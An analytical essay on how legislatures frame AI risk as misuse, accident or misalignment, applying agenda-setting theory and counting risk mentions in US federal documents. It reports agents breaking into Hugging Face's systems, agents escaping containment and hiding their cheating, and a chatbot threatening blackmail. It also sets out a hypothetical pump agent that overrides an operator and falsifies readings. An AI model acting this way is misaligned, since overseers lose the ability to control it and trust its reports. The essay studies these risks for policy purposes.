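# How legislatures frame AI risk: misuse, accident and misalignment

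## The three framings and where they come from

Lawmakers who want to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly frame its risk in one of three ways. The first is misuse, in which people use AI systems to do harm. The second is accident, in which a system fails at its job and hurts someone. The third is misalignment, in which a system competently pursues a goal that neither its developers nor its users intended. The choice of framing determines much of what a law contains. A statute against misuse deals mainly with criminals and with what companies let people do with their products. A statute against accidents looks much like product safety law. A statute against misalignment has to cover how companies train their models and what those models do inside the company before release.

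### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety approach, gives the example of a hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches skilled people at most mental work.

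An accident is unintended harm caused by a system that is unreliable, badly designed or wrongly deployed. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits something.

Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a bank pays its sales staff by the number of accounts they open, and the staff start opening accounts that no customer asked for. The staff are good at their jobs, but the bank rewarded the wrong thing. Something similar can happen with AI because developers do not write a model's goals line by line. They train the model by rewarding some outputs over others, and cannot fully predict what it will learn. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a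 company that hosts AI models. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, reports that the agents had a seemingly benign task and formed dangerous sub-goals. That September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it.

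*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, describes two well-known routes to this result. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as the bank did. Or the reward may be fine and the model may learn the wrong lesson from it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

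The coin experiment looks like a plain mistake. The difference between misalignment and an accident hardly matters at that scale, but it matters more as systems improve. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies for ordinary mistakes, since a more capable system makes fewer of them. But a more capable system with the wrong goal is better at reaching that goal. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that training rewards by mistake.

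### Loss of control

Legal texts that deal with misalignment usually name its worst outcome, loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, stop or oversee an AI system. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses nearly this definition. The UN General Assembly set up the panel, and Bengio co-chairs it. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus in research, laws or bills. They propose degrees of loss of control instead, from a "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, up to human extinction. If an agent escapes and engineers then shut it down,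 the incident is a loss of control under a loose definition but at most a near miss under a strict one.

Misalignment is a property of a system, whereas loss of control is a situation, and either can occur without the other. Bengio and colleagues say that losing control requires a system with the capability to undermine it, a propensity to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Misalignment accounts only for the propensity. Without the other two, it may lead to little more than a chatbot telling a user "I can blackmail you", a real case they describe. Loss of control can also result from misuse, if someone deliberately instructs a system to undermine human control. Stix and colleagues add that "pure malfunctions", with no unintended goal behind them, could also cause it. People could also gradually lose control by handing too many decisions to AI systems, without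 any system resisting them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it separately from the active kind.

Their February 2026 report concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for the severe scenarios. By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the Hugging Face breach to assess, and Bengio said of the three conditions that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory." Bengio also chaired the February report, so this is one prominent scientist updating on new evidence more than two bodies independently reaching the same view. The panel itself does not predict severe loss of control.

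### How the categories grew

A fairly small circle of researchers developed this vocabulary about ten years ago. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined "accidents" as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean, or switch off its own vision because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. People would now call the first two misalignment, since the robot does exactly what it is rewarded for, and the last two mistakes, but the paper called all four accidents. The word was partly a choice of tone, since the paper argued that talk of superintelligent machines with the wrong objective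 tends to become speculative and that practical engineering problems make a better subject.

Two of the same researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, were also among the 26 people who wrote the companion piece on deliberate harm, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). The report covers practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, from automated phishing to drone attacks and mass surveillance. It explicitly leaves unintended harm to the AI safety literature. It also excludes dangers that arise between actors who mean no harm, such as a "race to the bottom" in which competing developers skimp on safety, though it calls those dangers real and urgent.

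Allan Dafoe, another of the 26, took up that remainder a year later with Remco Zwetsloot. They wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become a prevailing approach, but that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. The two categories work well enough, they argued, if changing one individual's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely, but often it would have made little difference. They suggested that, "as with an avalanche," it may then be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Harm of this kind, which has no single culprit and arises from how AI changes incentives, markets or power, is called structural risk. Their example was the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one disputed reading, pushed governments into all-or-nothing mobilisation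 even though the trains ran as intended.

A better example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, where incentives contributed to what first looked like a technical accident. Commentators initially blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. An oversensitive brake would have made the car look worse than its competitors, and the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

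Some researchers disliked the word "accident" for a different reason. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected that it excuses developers who should have known better ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival). Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah seems right about ordinary usage, and product liability law can likewise hold manufacturers liable for accidents. Steven Byrnes replied that newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody would have to want it to, and keep assuming so after repeated correction. That is one person's experience in conversation, but it suggests why misuse may be the easiest framing to get across, including to legislators.

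The two main current schemes differ over where misalignment belongs. Shah and colleagues sort risks by what drives them and give misalignment its own category. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the real world is complicated. For example, an agent running a power grid may overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from incentives and culture. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they put loss of control under malfunctions, along with fabricated facts and faulty code.

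| Scheme | Deliberate harm | Unreliable system | Unintended goal | No single culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Not covered | Accident | Accident | Not covered |
| Brundage and colleagues | Malicious use | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structural risk |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake | Misalignment | Structural risk |
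| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (loss of control) | Systemic risk |

Sources that use the same label can define it differently. Google DeepMind's definition of misuse requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it excludes a government that builds its own system to persecute dissidents. Brundage and colleagues judge intent from the victim's side and would include that government. Google DeepMind also defines misalignment very broadly, as any harm that originates in the model or its training and that the designers would not endorse. This includes a lending model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias, which most legislators would call discrimination.

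### What a framing does

Researchers use these categories to sort risks, but in politics they also work as framings. The usual definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in 1993 that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. These four parts tend to go together. Someone who accepts that a criminal caused a harm is already close to accepting that the remedy is punishment. Political scientists call the part about cause and blame a causal story.

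Suppose a town's water utility has put an AI agent in charge of its pumps. One night the pressure rises far above the limit, a main bursts, and 40,000 people lose running water for two days.

In the misuse framing, the culprit is an extortionist who got hold of an operator's password and instructed the agent to raise the pressure. Legislators respond with criminal penalties, stricter access controls at utilities, and perhaps a duty on AI companies to watch for customers who ask about pumping stations.

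In the accident framing, an AI agent had no record that a valve was closed for repair and pumped against it. Blame falls on the vendor for selling a poorly tested product, or on the utility for installing it without asking enough questions. The remedies are testing, certification, liability for damage, and human sign-off on dangerous settings, all familiar from other machinery.

In the misalignment version, the developer trained the agent to minimize low-pressure alarms, and the agent learned to do this by keeping the pressure very high. When an operator tried to lower the setting, the agent overrode the command and reported a normal reading. Nobody attacked the utility, and the agent had full information about the valve. Blame is harder to assign because the developer trained the agent but did not intend this behavior and may not have been able to foresee it. The remedies come earlier, in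 pre-release tests for concealment and resistance to correction, limits on what an agent may do unsupervised, and a shutdown switch that the agent cannot reach.

The same water main bursts in all three versions, so telling them apart takes evidence of the cause. Evidence of the extortionist would be in the login records, of the closed valve in the maintenance file, and of the badly chosen reward with the developer. A legislative committee that hears about the flood the next morning will have none of this evidence, and will probably start from whichever explanation its members already know.

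Legislatures leave three main kinds of record of how they frame AI risk. Bills are easy to introduce and most never become law, so they show what individual members, and the groups that help them draft, want others to notice. Enacted laws show what survived bargaining, lobbying and the threat of a veto, so they are better evidence of what a majority would accept than of what anyone feared most. Hearings show whom a committee chose to listen to and how members talk when they are not drafting, though the chair usually picks most of the witnesses. Loss of control appears both in California's Senate Bill 53 and in the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, but only the California text has been enacted and imposes duties.

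### The problem of overlap

The main objection to sorting legislative attention in this way is that the categories overlap. If a thief steals a misaligned model, whatever follows is both misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, and say that their areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A lawyer may call a misaligned model a defective product and sue under ordinary product liability rules. The Hugging Face breach also has two official readings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's default interpretation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which would make the breach an accident. The panel then raises what it considers the graver concern, that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

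For studying legislatures, the categories only need to describe how lawmakers assign causes, and lawmakers can assign two at once. The objection would be serious if the categories had to give every harm exactly one true cause. A bill that punishes the theft of models and also requires tests for resistance to shutdown counts under both misuse and misalignment. This overlap makes counting harder, because two careful readers may code the same clause differently.

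The distinction still matters when the framings overlap, because the remedies can work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist as well. They think that alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and that good governance is essential in the meantime. At the water utility, a perfectly obedient agent would have done what the well-meaning developer intended, but it would also have carried out the extortionist's instructions.

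## What agenda-setting research predicts

Legislators can deal with only a small share of the problems that people bring to them. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which of these problems get their attention. Political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly through issues such as crime, nuclear power and pesticides. Their theories suggest that misuse, accident and misalignment would get different amounts of attention from a legislature even if all three were equally dangerous.

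### How a problem reaches the agenda

In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon described three mostly separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem for government, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, sometimes years before anyone asks for them, and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or at odds with accepted values. The political stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the results of elections. Major change becomes likely when the three streams meet. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. He called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They tend to have a favourite solution ready and attach it to whatever problem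 has just become prominent.

After a water main bursts, a legislator who blames an extortionist can borrow penalties from existing computer-crime law. If the legislator blames a misaligned AI agent and specialists have not developed working tests for concealment, the policy window may close before there is anything to enact.

Policy on an issue can stay almost the same for decades and then change completely within a few years. Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace both patterns to limited attention. A government, like a person, can concentrate on only a few things at once, so it leaves most issues to small communities of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the relevant interest groups. These communities make small adjustments and resist large ones. A community dominated by a single interest is a policy monopoly. A monopoly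 needs a supportive policy image, a picture of the issue that mixes facts with emotional appeal.

Nuclear power is the standard example. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 believed it would make electricity "too cheap to meter", but two decades later thought it dangerous and somehow devious. Opponents had replaced the image of progress with one of danger, and the policy monopoly began to collapse.

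American government has many venues, or institutions with authority over an issue, such as committees, agencies, courts and state legislatures. This helps challengers, because if they lose in one venue they can try another, and different venues can be receptive to different definitions of the same issue at the same time. An armed services committee will tend to hear about AI as a weapon, and a consumer protection committee will tend to hear about it as a defective product. Hardly any legislature has a committee whose traditional work includes machines that pursue the wrong goal. The choice of venue can also bring old party conflicts into a new issue. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) calls this "subsystem shopping" and studies it in early American AI policymaking, which at first looked bipartisan.

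Once an issue spreads beyond specialists, attention to it can generate more attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about crime and congressional hearings on crime all increased together, while many American cities had riots. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors could not say which of the three trends was the primary cause.

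Sometimes a single event starts the process. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters, defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively uncommon, does harm concentrated in a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. Such an event does not produce a law by itself. Birkland found that earthquakes did more to advance legislation than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to argue for it. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars fit his definition fairly well. Until the incidents of 2026, misalignment had appeared mostly in laboratory results, which hurt nobody and which few people outside the field hear about.

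### Who gets the blame

Deborah Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) deals most directly with blame. Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem only when people attribute it to human action rather than bad luck. She sorted causal stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the consequence.

| | Intended consequence | Unintended consequence |
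|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause: someone acts in order to bring about the harm, as in an assault or a successful conspiracy | Inadvertent cause: someone acts on purpose, but the harm is a side effect or comes from carelessness or neglect |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: someone's will works through an intervening agent, such as a machine or a brainwashed person | Accidental cause: nobody directs what happens or wants the result, as with an earthquake or a machine that runs amok |

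A case can easily be moved from one cell to another. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook treatment of Stone's scheme, puts companies that chose profits over pollution control under intentional cause. Those companies presumably wanted the profits and tolerated the pollution, so a strict reader would call the cause inadvertent. Stone expected those who want government to act to push a story towards intent, and those who face blame to push it towards accident or at least towards an unforeseeable side effect.

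Misuse belongs under Stone's intentional cause. If an AI agent carries out most of the crime, the story moves closer to mechanical cause, but a person still intends the crime. What AI researchers call an accident mostly belongs under inadvertent cause. In the water utility example, the vendor and the utility both acted on purpose, if carelessly. Only a fault that no reasonable care could have prevented would count as accidental in Stone's sense.

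Misalignment fits badly in every cell. The developer of the water agent trained it on purpose and did not want a burst main, which suggests inadvertent cause. But this treats the agent's behaviour as a by-product and leaves out that the agent overrode an operator and reported a false reading. Intentional cause would capture that part, with the agent as the culprit, since it pursued its goal and reached it. However, courts attribute intentions to people and, through them, to companies, but not to software, so the agent could not be a defendant. Mechanical cause requires the agent to have been carrying out someone's will, and a misaligned agent is by definition not doing what its developers or users wanted. The remaining cell groups out-of-control machines with earthquakes, as events for which nobody is to blame and which leave little to legislate about except emergency planning.

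Legislators who take up misalignment will therefore be tempted to describe it as recklessness or as an unforeseeable accident. Critics of a company can say that it knew about the danger and went ahead, and the company can reply that nobody could have foreseen what the model learned. Either claim may be true, but a law based on the first will punish recklessness, and a law based on the second will probably fund research. Neither law would necessarily require anyone to test whether a model resists correction.

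Stone also thought a causal story does better if its proponents are prominent, if it suits the national mood and widely held values, and if its remedy does not take much power or wealth away from anyone. The misalignment story has prominent proponents, including Yoshua Bengio. But its remedy, outside control over how companies train and use their models, would take power from some of the richest companies in the world.

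The classification is better established than its effects on opinion. Stone's theory became influential long before researchers had tested much of it. Adams (2012) noted that, 23 years after Stone's article, experimental research on policy narratives had not yet examined their causal element.

### Who bears the burden, and what never comes up

Whom a law burdens depends both on who is blamed and on whether they can defend themselves. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, sort groups by their power and public image. Advantaged groups, such as business and the elderly, are powerful and well regarded. Contenders, such as big unions and the rich, are powerful but resented. Dependents, such as children, are weak but liked. Deviants, such as criminals, are weak and disliked. Politicians can punish deviants without fearing retaliation at the polls and can expect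 approval from everyone else, so they impose heavier burdens on deviants than an effective policy would require.

A government can pursue almost any goal by targeting any of several groups. To reduce infant mortality, it could pay for the health care of women with high-risk pregnancies, restrict carcinogens, or make it a crime to take drugs while pregnant. Schneider and Ingram point out that a politician could defend all three as ways to save infants, though they have very different consequences for pregnant women. Similarly, a legislature that wants to prevent AI-assisted attacks could punish the attackers or require developers to build safer models.

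AI developers are hard to place in this scheme. They look advantaged as businesses and employers of scientists, and Schneider and Ingram expect officials to offer such groups self-regulation first. But they also look like contenders, because they are very rich companies that many people distrust. For contenders, officials prefer laws that the public believes are burdensome but that have few real effects, and these laws tend to be complex and vague. The burdens can become real when public attention rises.

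Schneider and Ingram assigned groups to the four types by judgement, and said that no research had yet asked elected officials where they would put them. *Social Construction and Policy Design* (Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues) counts 111 empirical applications of the theory between 1993 and 2013. Yet *Reproducible and Replicable* (Kreitzer and Smith, 2018) reports that nobody had systematically sorted politically important groups into the four types. Robert Lieberman made a more basic objection in *Social Construction (Continued)* (Lieberman, Ingram and Schneider), an exchange with the theory's creators. He called the theory circular, since a group's image shapes policy and policy shapes the group's image. The objection is serious if a researcher uses a harsh law as evidence that its targets were weak and unpopular, but less so if the researcher measures power and popularity before the law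 passes.

Some issues never reach a fight over burdens. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that political scientists looked for power only where someone made a decision. Powerful people can also use accepted values and procedures to limit decisions to "safe" issues, which Bachrach and Baratz called nondecision-making. They also discussed anticipated reactions. If a president sends Congress only bills that it will like, they may all pass, but this hardly shows power over Congress. Similarly, a legislator who expects AI companies to fight a clause on internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release) may never draft it. The companies then get their way without lobbying, and researchers have no vote to study.

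It is plausible that powerful groups keep some issues off the agenda, but this is very hard to prove. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argued that the concept of a nondecision confuses covert control with a general bias in the system and does not help empirical research. The criticism applies fairly well to AI. If a legislature ignores misalignment, its members may be under pressure from industry, but they may also have never heard of the problem, or may have reasonably judged that fraud was more urgent. Showing that a nondecision occurred takes better evidence than silence, such as a clause that disappeared from a draft after a meeting with lobbyists.

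### An application to American AI policy

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, applied Kingdon's theory to American AI policy in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023). He coded around 2,300 pages in 63 strategic documents that the federal government had selected, all from 2016 to 2020, before the current generation of chatbots existed. He wanted to know whether officials treated AI as a traditional matter of innovation and national competition or had adopted a newer approach that emphasises social goals and public participation.

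Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, as were 84% of the indicators (statistics and other signs that officials use to show that a problem exists). Forty documents mentioned a traditional event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes were already in the news, but the documents hardly mentioned them or the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It seems that even sudden, visible and well-reported harms can go largely unmentioned in official strategy.

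The 96% needs some care because Schiff defined a focusing event much more broadly than Birkland did, including technical advances and AI victories at games. Much of the figure therefore reflects officials who cited achievements and foreign rivals as reasons to act, rather than officials who chose one kind of disaster over another.

All three framings of AI risk have some counterpart in Schiff's list of problems. "Misuse and hostile actors" and "performance and reliability" both appear under traditional problems. "Value alignment" appears with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable groups, and these five together account for only about 16% of all mentions. Value alignment can also mean respect for human values in general, so some of its mentions may not concern machines with the wrong goals. Artificial general intelligence came up fewer than 63 times, less than once per document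 on average, so Schiff left it out of the analysis. He left out misinformation, which is usually a form of misuse, for the same reason, so the more speculative risks were not the only ones rarely mentioned.

Mentions were a poor guide to priorities. Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Ethical language was most common in introductions and mission statements and less common where the documents discussed solutions.

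Schiff offers three tentative explanations. Officials prefer problems that seem to have a technical fix, and they avoid solutions that conflict with American attitudes to business and innovation. They also lack suitable venues for some concerns. The federal road safety agency is comfortable addressing the safety of autonomous vehicles but has no tools for dealing with inequality. Schiff developed these explanations for social and ethical issues, but the ones about technical fixes and venues apply at least as well to misalignment. In 2019 the federal standards agency doubted that there was enough scientific basis for standards on ethical considerations in AI, and tests for hidden goals were hardly more developed.

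The study covers mainly executive agencies, which may behave differently from legislators, and Schiff did all the coding himself. A follow-up, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), again finds that economic, geopolitical and ethical framings of AI are especially prominent among people who try to influence policy. A legislator who uses those three framings has no obvious place for an AI system that resists correction.

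### Five predictions

Applied to the three framings of AI risk, these theories yield five predictions.

1. Attention goes to harms that fit existing committees and laws. AI-generated fraud fits fraud law, and a crash fits the work of a transport regulator. This follows from Baumgartner and Jones on venues and from Schiff's third explanation. Evidence against it would be legislatures that regularly set up new bodies or legal concepts for AI before they adapt the old ones, or bills that give as much space to harms without an institutional home as to harms with one.

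2. Legislatures act first on harms with a human culprit. This is Stone's theory applied to misuse, and it helps that nobody defends the culprit. Baumgartner and Jones treat child abuse and drug abuse as issues without politically legitimate opponents, and AI-assisted terrorism is surely another. The prediction fails if legislatures commonly impose binding duties to prevent system failures before they create offences for deliberate harm. The harms have to be of similar age and severity for the comparison to be fair.

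3. Burdens fall on disliked or weak groups before powerful firms. The main evidence against this would be costly, enforceable duties on large AI developers that came before penalties for the people who misuse their products. A law that merely tells developers to publish documents they already write would not count against it, since Schneider and Ingram expect symbolic burdens on contenders. Researchers therefore have to look at what compliance costs, or the prediction can explain away any law at all.

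4. Misalignment gets little attention until a focusing event. It has no obvious venue, no human culprit and few ready-made solutions, so it needs an outside push more than misuse does. Extensive provisions on misalignment from before the incidents of 2026 would count against this, and so would a lack of any increase afterwards. California's Senate Bill 53 already rules out the strongest version, because it covered loss of control in 2025. A weaker version survives if such provisions were rare and brief next to those on misuse.

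5. Attention then fades unless a new institution holds it. The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public alarm about a problem gives way to boredom once people realise what a solution would cost. But institutions that governments create during the alarm can outlast it, as Baumgartner and colleagues emphasise. Years of sustained attention without a new institution would count against the prediction, as would a new institution that soon stopped working on the problem. Hearings alone are a poor measure here, because an effective agency may handle an issue quietly for years.

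Predictions 2 and 3 usually agree, since most people who misuse AI are neither popular nor powerful. They differ when a leading developer knowingly hides a dangerous test result. Stone's theory suggests an early law because there is a human culprit, while Schneider and Ingram's suggests a late or weak one because the culprit is powerful. Laws on concealment by developers are therefore a better test of the two theories than laws on deepfakes, which both theories explain equally well.

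Legislators may also simply be responding to harms as they happen, which would explain much of this pattern. People used AI for fraud and sexual deepfakes years before agents broke out of test environments, and a sensible, unbiased legislature might have dealt with these problems in that order. The agenda-setting theories add to this explanation only where attention departs from the evidence, for instance where a well-documented harm without a culprit gets less attention than a speculative harm with one.

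### Explaining the past and forecasting

These theories explain past attention better than they forecast it. A historian can tell that a policy window was open in 1968 because the crime law passed, but an observer in 1966 would have found that much harder to predict. Kingdon's theory identifies the conditions for a window but not when it will open, and a researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always find a problem, a solution and a favourable mood that came together beforehand.

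Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy change to a pile of sand on which grains fall slowly and steadily. Most of the resulting landslides are small, but a few are huge, and even a huge one can have a small cause. If legislatures work like this, we can safely expect long quiet periods and occasional upheavals, but the next incident may or may not set one off. This also complicates prediction 4, because attention to misalignment could build up from many small reports without a focusing event.

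Practical guides to agenda-setting have the same difficulty. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reviews this literature for policymakers and draws four strategies from it. The right strategy depends on the problem, the policy and the political context. That may be good advice, but a forecaster would need to know the context in advance.

A weakness of the five predictions is that they mostly test whether the theories fit the existing record, since many of the relevant bills and laws predate the incidents of 2026. Prediction 5 is the main exception because it concerns the next several years. Some commentators do make forecasts. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht predicted a brief window for American AI policy right after the November 2026 midterm elections, followed by political chaos once the next primaries begin. In early December 2026, it was too soon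 to tell whether he was right.

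## Counting the risks named in bills and official documents

One way to test these predictions is to count how many official documents about AI mention each kind of risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) does this for 684 US federal documents. Only 38 mention AI systems pursuing goals of their own, whereas 261 mention systems that are unreliable or not good enough for the job. Three kinds of deliberate harm appear in 160, 130 and 112 documents. Misalignment is clearly the rarest of the three framings, but the figures do not show whether misuse or accident is more common.

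### How the federal count works

The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws and policies about AI. *Introducing AGORA* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes the archive, which launched in July 2024 with several hundred documents. Daniel Schiff, who had earlier coded the 63 federal strategy documents by hand, helped create it. AGORA now includes most federal laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, most executive orders, and a selection of other agency documents. Hung and colleagues kept the federal documents whose latest major step, such as a proposal or an enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Their count therefore covers executive agencies as well as Congress.

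The risk categories come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a database of more than 1,700 risks that researchers have extracted from 74 earlier classifications and sorted into 24 categories. One category, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", closely matches the misalignment framing because its definition mentions both of the familiar routes to misalignment.

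The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each document and scored it from 1 to 3 for each risk category. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in at most a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3, which Hung and colleagues call good coverage, means it sets out measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. "Good" here means detailed, so a badly designed measure would also score 3 if its drafters described it fully.

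Hung and colleagues calculate two figures from these scores. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3 for a risk, and depth is the share of that group that scores 3. For AI pursuing its own goals, 28 documents scored 2 and 10 scored 3, so the breadth is 38 out of 684 (5.6%) and the depth is 10 out of 38 (26%).

### The three framings in federal documents

The table below sorts Hung and colleagues' categories by framing, which they do not do themselves. It includes only the categories most directly relevant to the three framings and to structural risk.

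| Framing | Category | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 39% |
| Misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 43% |
| Accident | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27% |
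| Accident | False or misleading information, produced inadvertently | 91 | 13.3% | 25 | 27% |
| Accident | Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29% |
| Misalignment | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26% |
| More than one | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22% |
| More than one | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 33% |
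| Structural risk | Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16% |
| Structural risk | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 5% |
| Structural risk | Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11% |

The three misuse counts add up to 402, but this total may count some documents more than once, since a bill about deepfakes may deal with both scams and election propaganda. The number of documents that mention misuse is between 160, if every document in the two smaller categories is also in the largest, and 402, if no document is in more than one. Even the lower figure is four times the count for misalignment. The accident categories have the same problem, and together they cover at least 261 documents. Misuse could therefore appear in many more documents than accident, or in many fewer.

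Documents that mention one of the misuse categories go on to describe specific measures about 40% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the accident categories. This may be because drafters can adapt existing penalties for fraud, while standards for reliable systems still have to be written. The difference gives some support to the prediction that legislatures act first on harms with a human culprit. The support is limited because Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents, so their figures don't show which harms legislatures acted on first.

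Misalignment is rare in these documents, but those that mention it treat it in about as much detail as other documents treat accidents. Only 38 documents mention it, so a few scoring errors could change this result. If the model wrongly scored three of them as minimal or good, the correct share of good scores could be anywhere from 18% to 34%.

Exposure to toxic content and environmental harm also come up in 38 documents each. Toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material, gets good coverage in 17 of its 38 documents, the highest depth of all. Misalignment gets good coverage in ten, and environmental harm in only two. This may be because the few drafters who write about misalignment are particularly interested in it and have specific tests or duties in mind, whereas many of those who mention AI's energy use do so in passing.

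### Categories that fit more than one framing

The most common category, security vulnerabilities and attacks, covers flaws in AI systems that let someone gain access, steal data or make a system behave unsafely. It seems to include both accident and misuse, because nobody intends the vulnerability but the person who exploits it intends harm. At the water utility, both the extortionist's use of an operator's password to take over the pumps and the utility's failure to protect that password would fit this category. Most documents in the category probably have little to do with misalignment, but the count does not separate out those that do.

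The category of dangerous capabilities is even harder to place. It covers systems that are good at things such as deception, weapons development, hacking and copying themselves. Under its definition, the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure, so it spans all three framings. It includes both a bill that requires testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, which is about misuse, and one that requires testing whether a model can copy itself to another computer, which is probably about loss of control.

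The count of 38 documents on misalignment may be too low, because some lawmakers may deal with misalignment through a system's dangerous capabilities and never discuss its goals. If all 123 documents on dangerous capabilities were about misaligned systems, and none were among the 38, misalignment would reach 161 documents, about the same as the largest single misuse category. That assumption is extreme, since the list of capabilities includes weapons and cyber-offence. The real figure is probably above 38 and far below 161.

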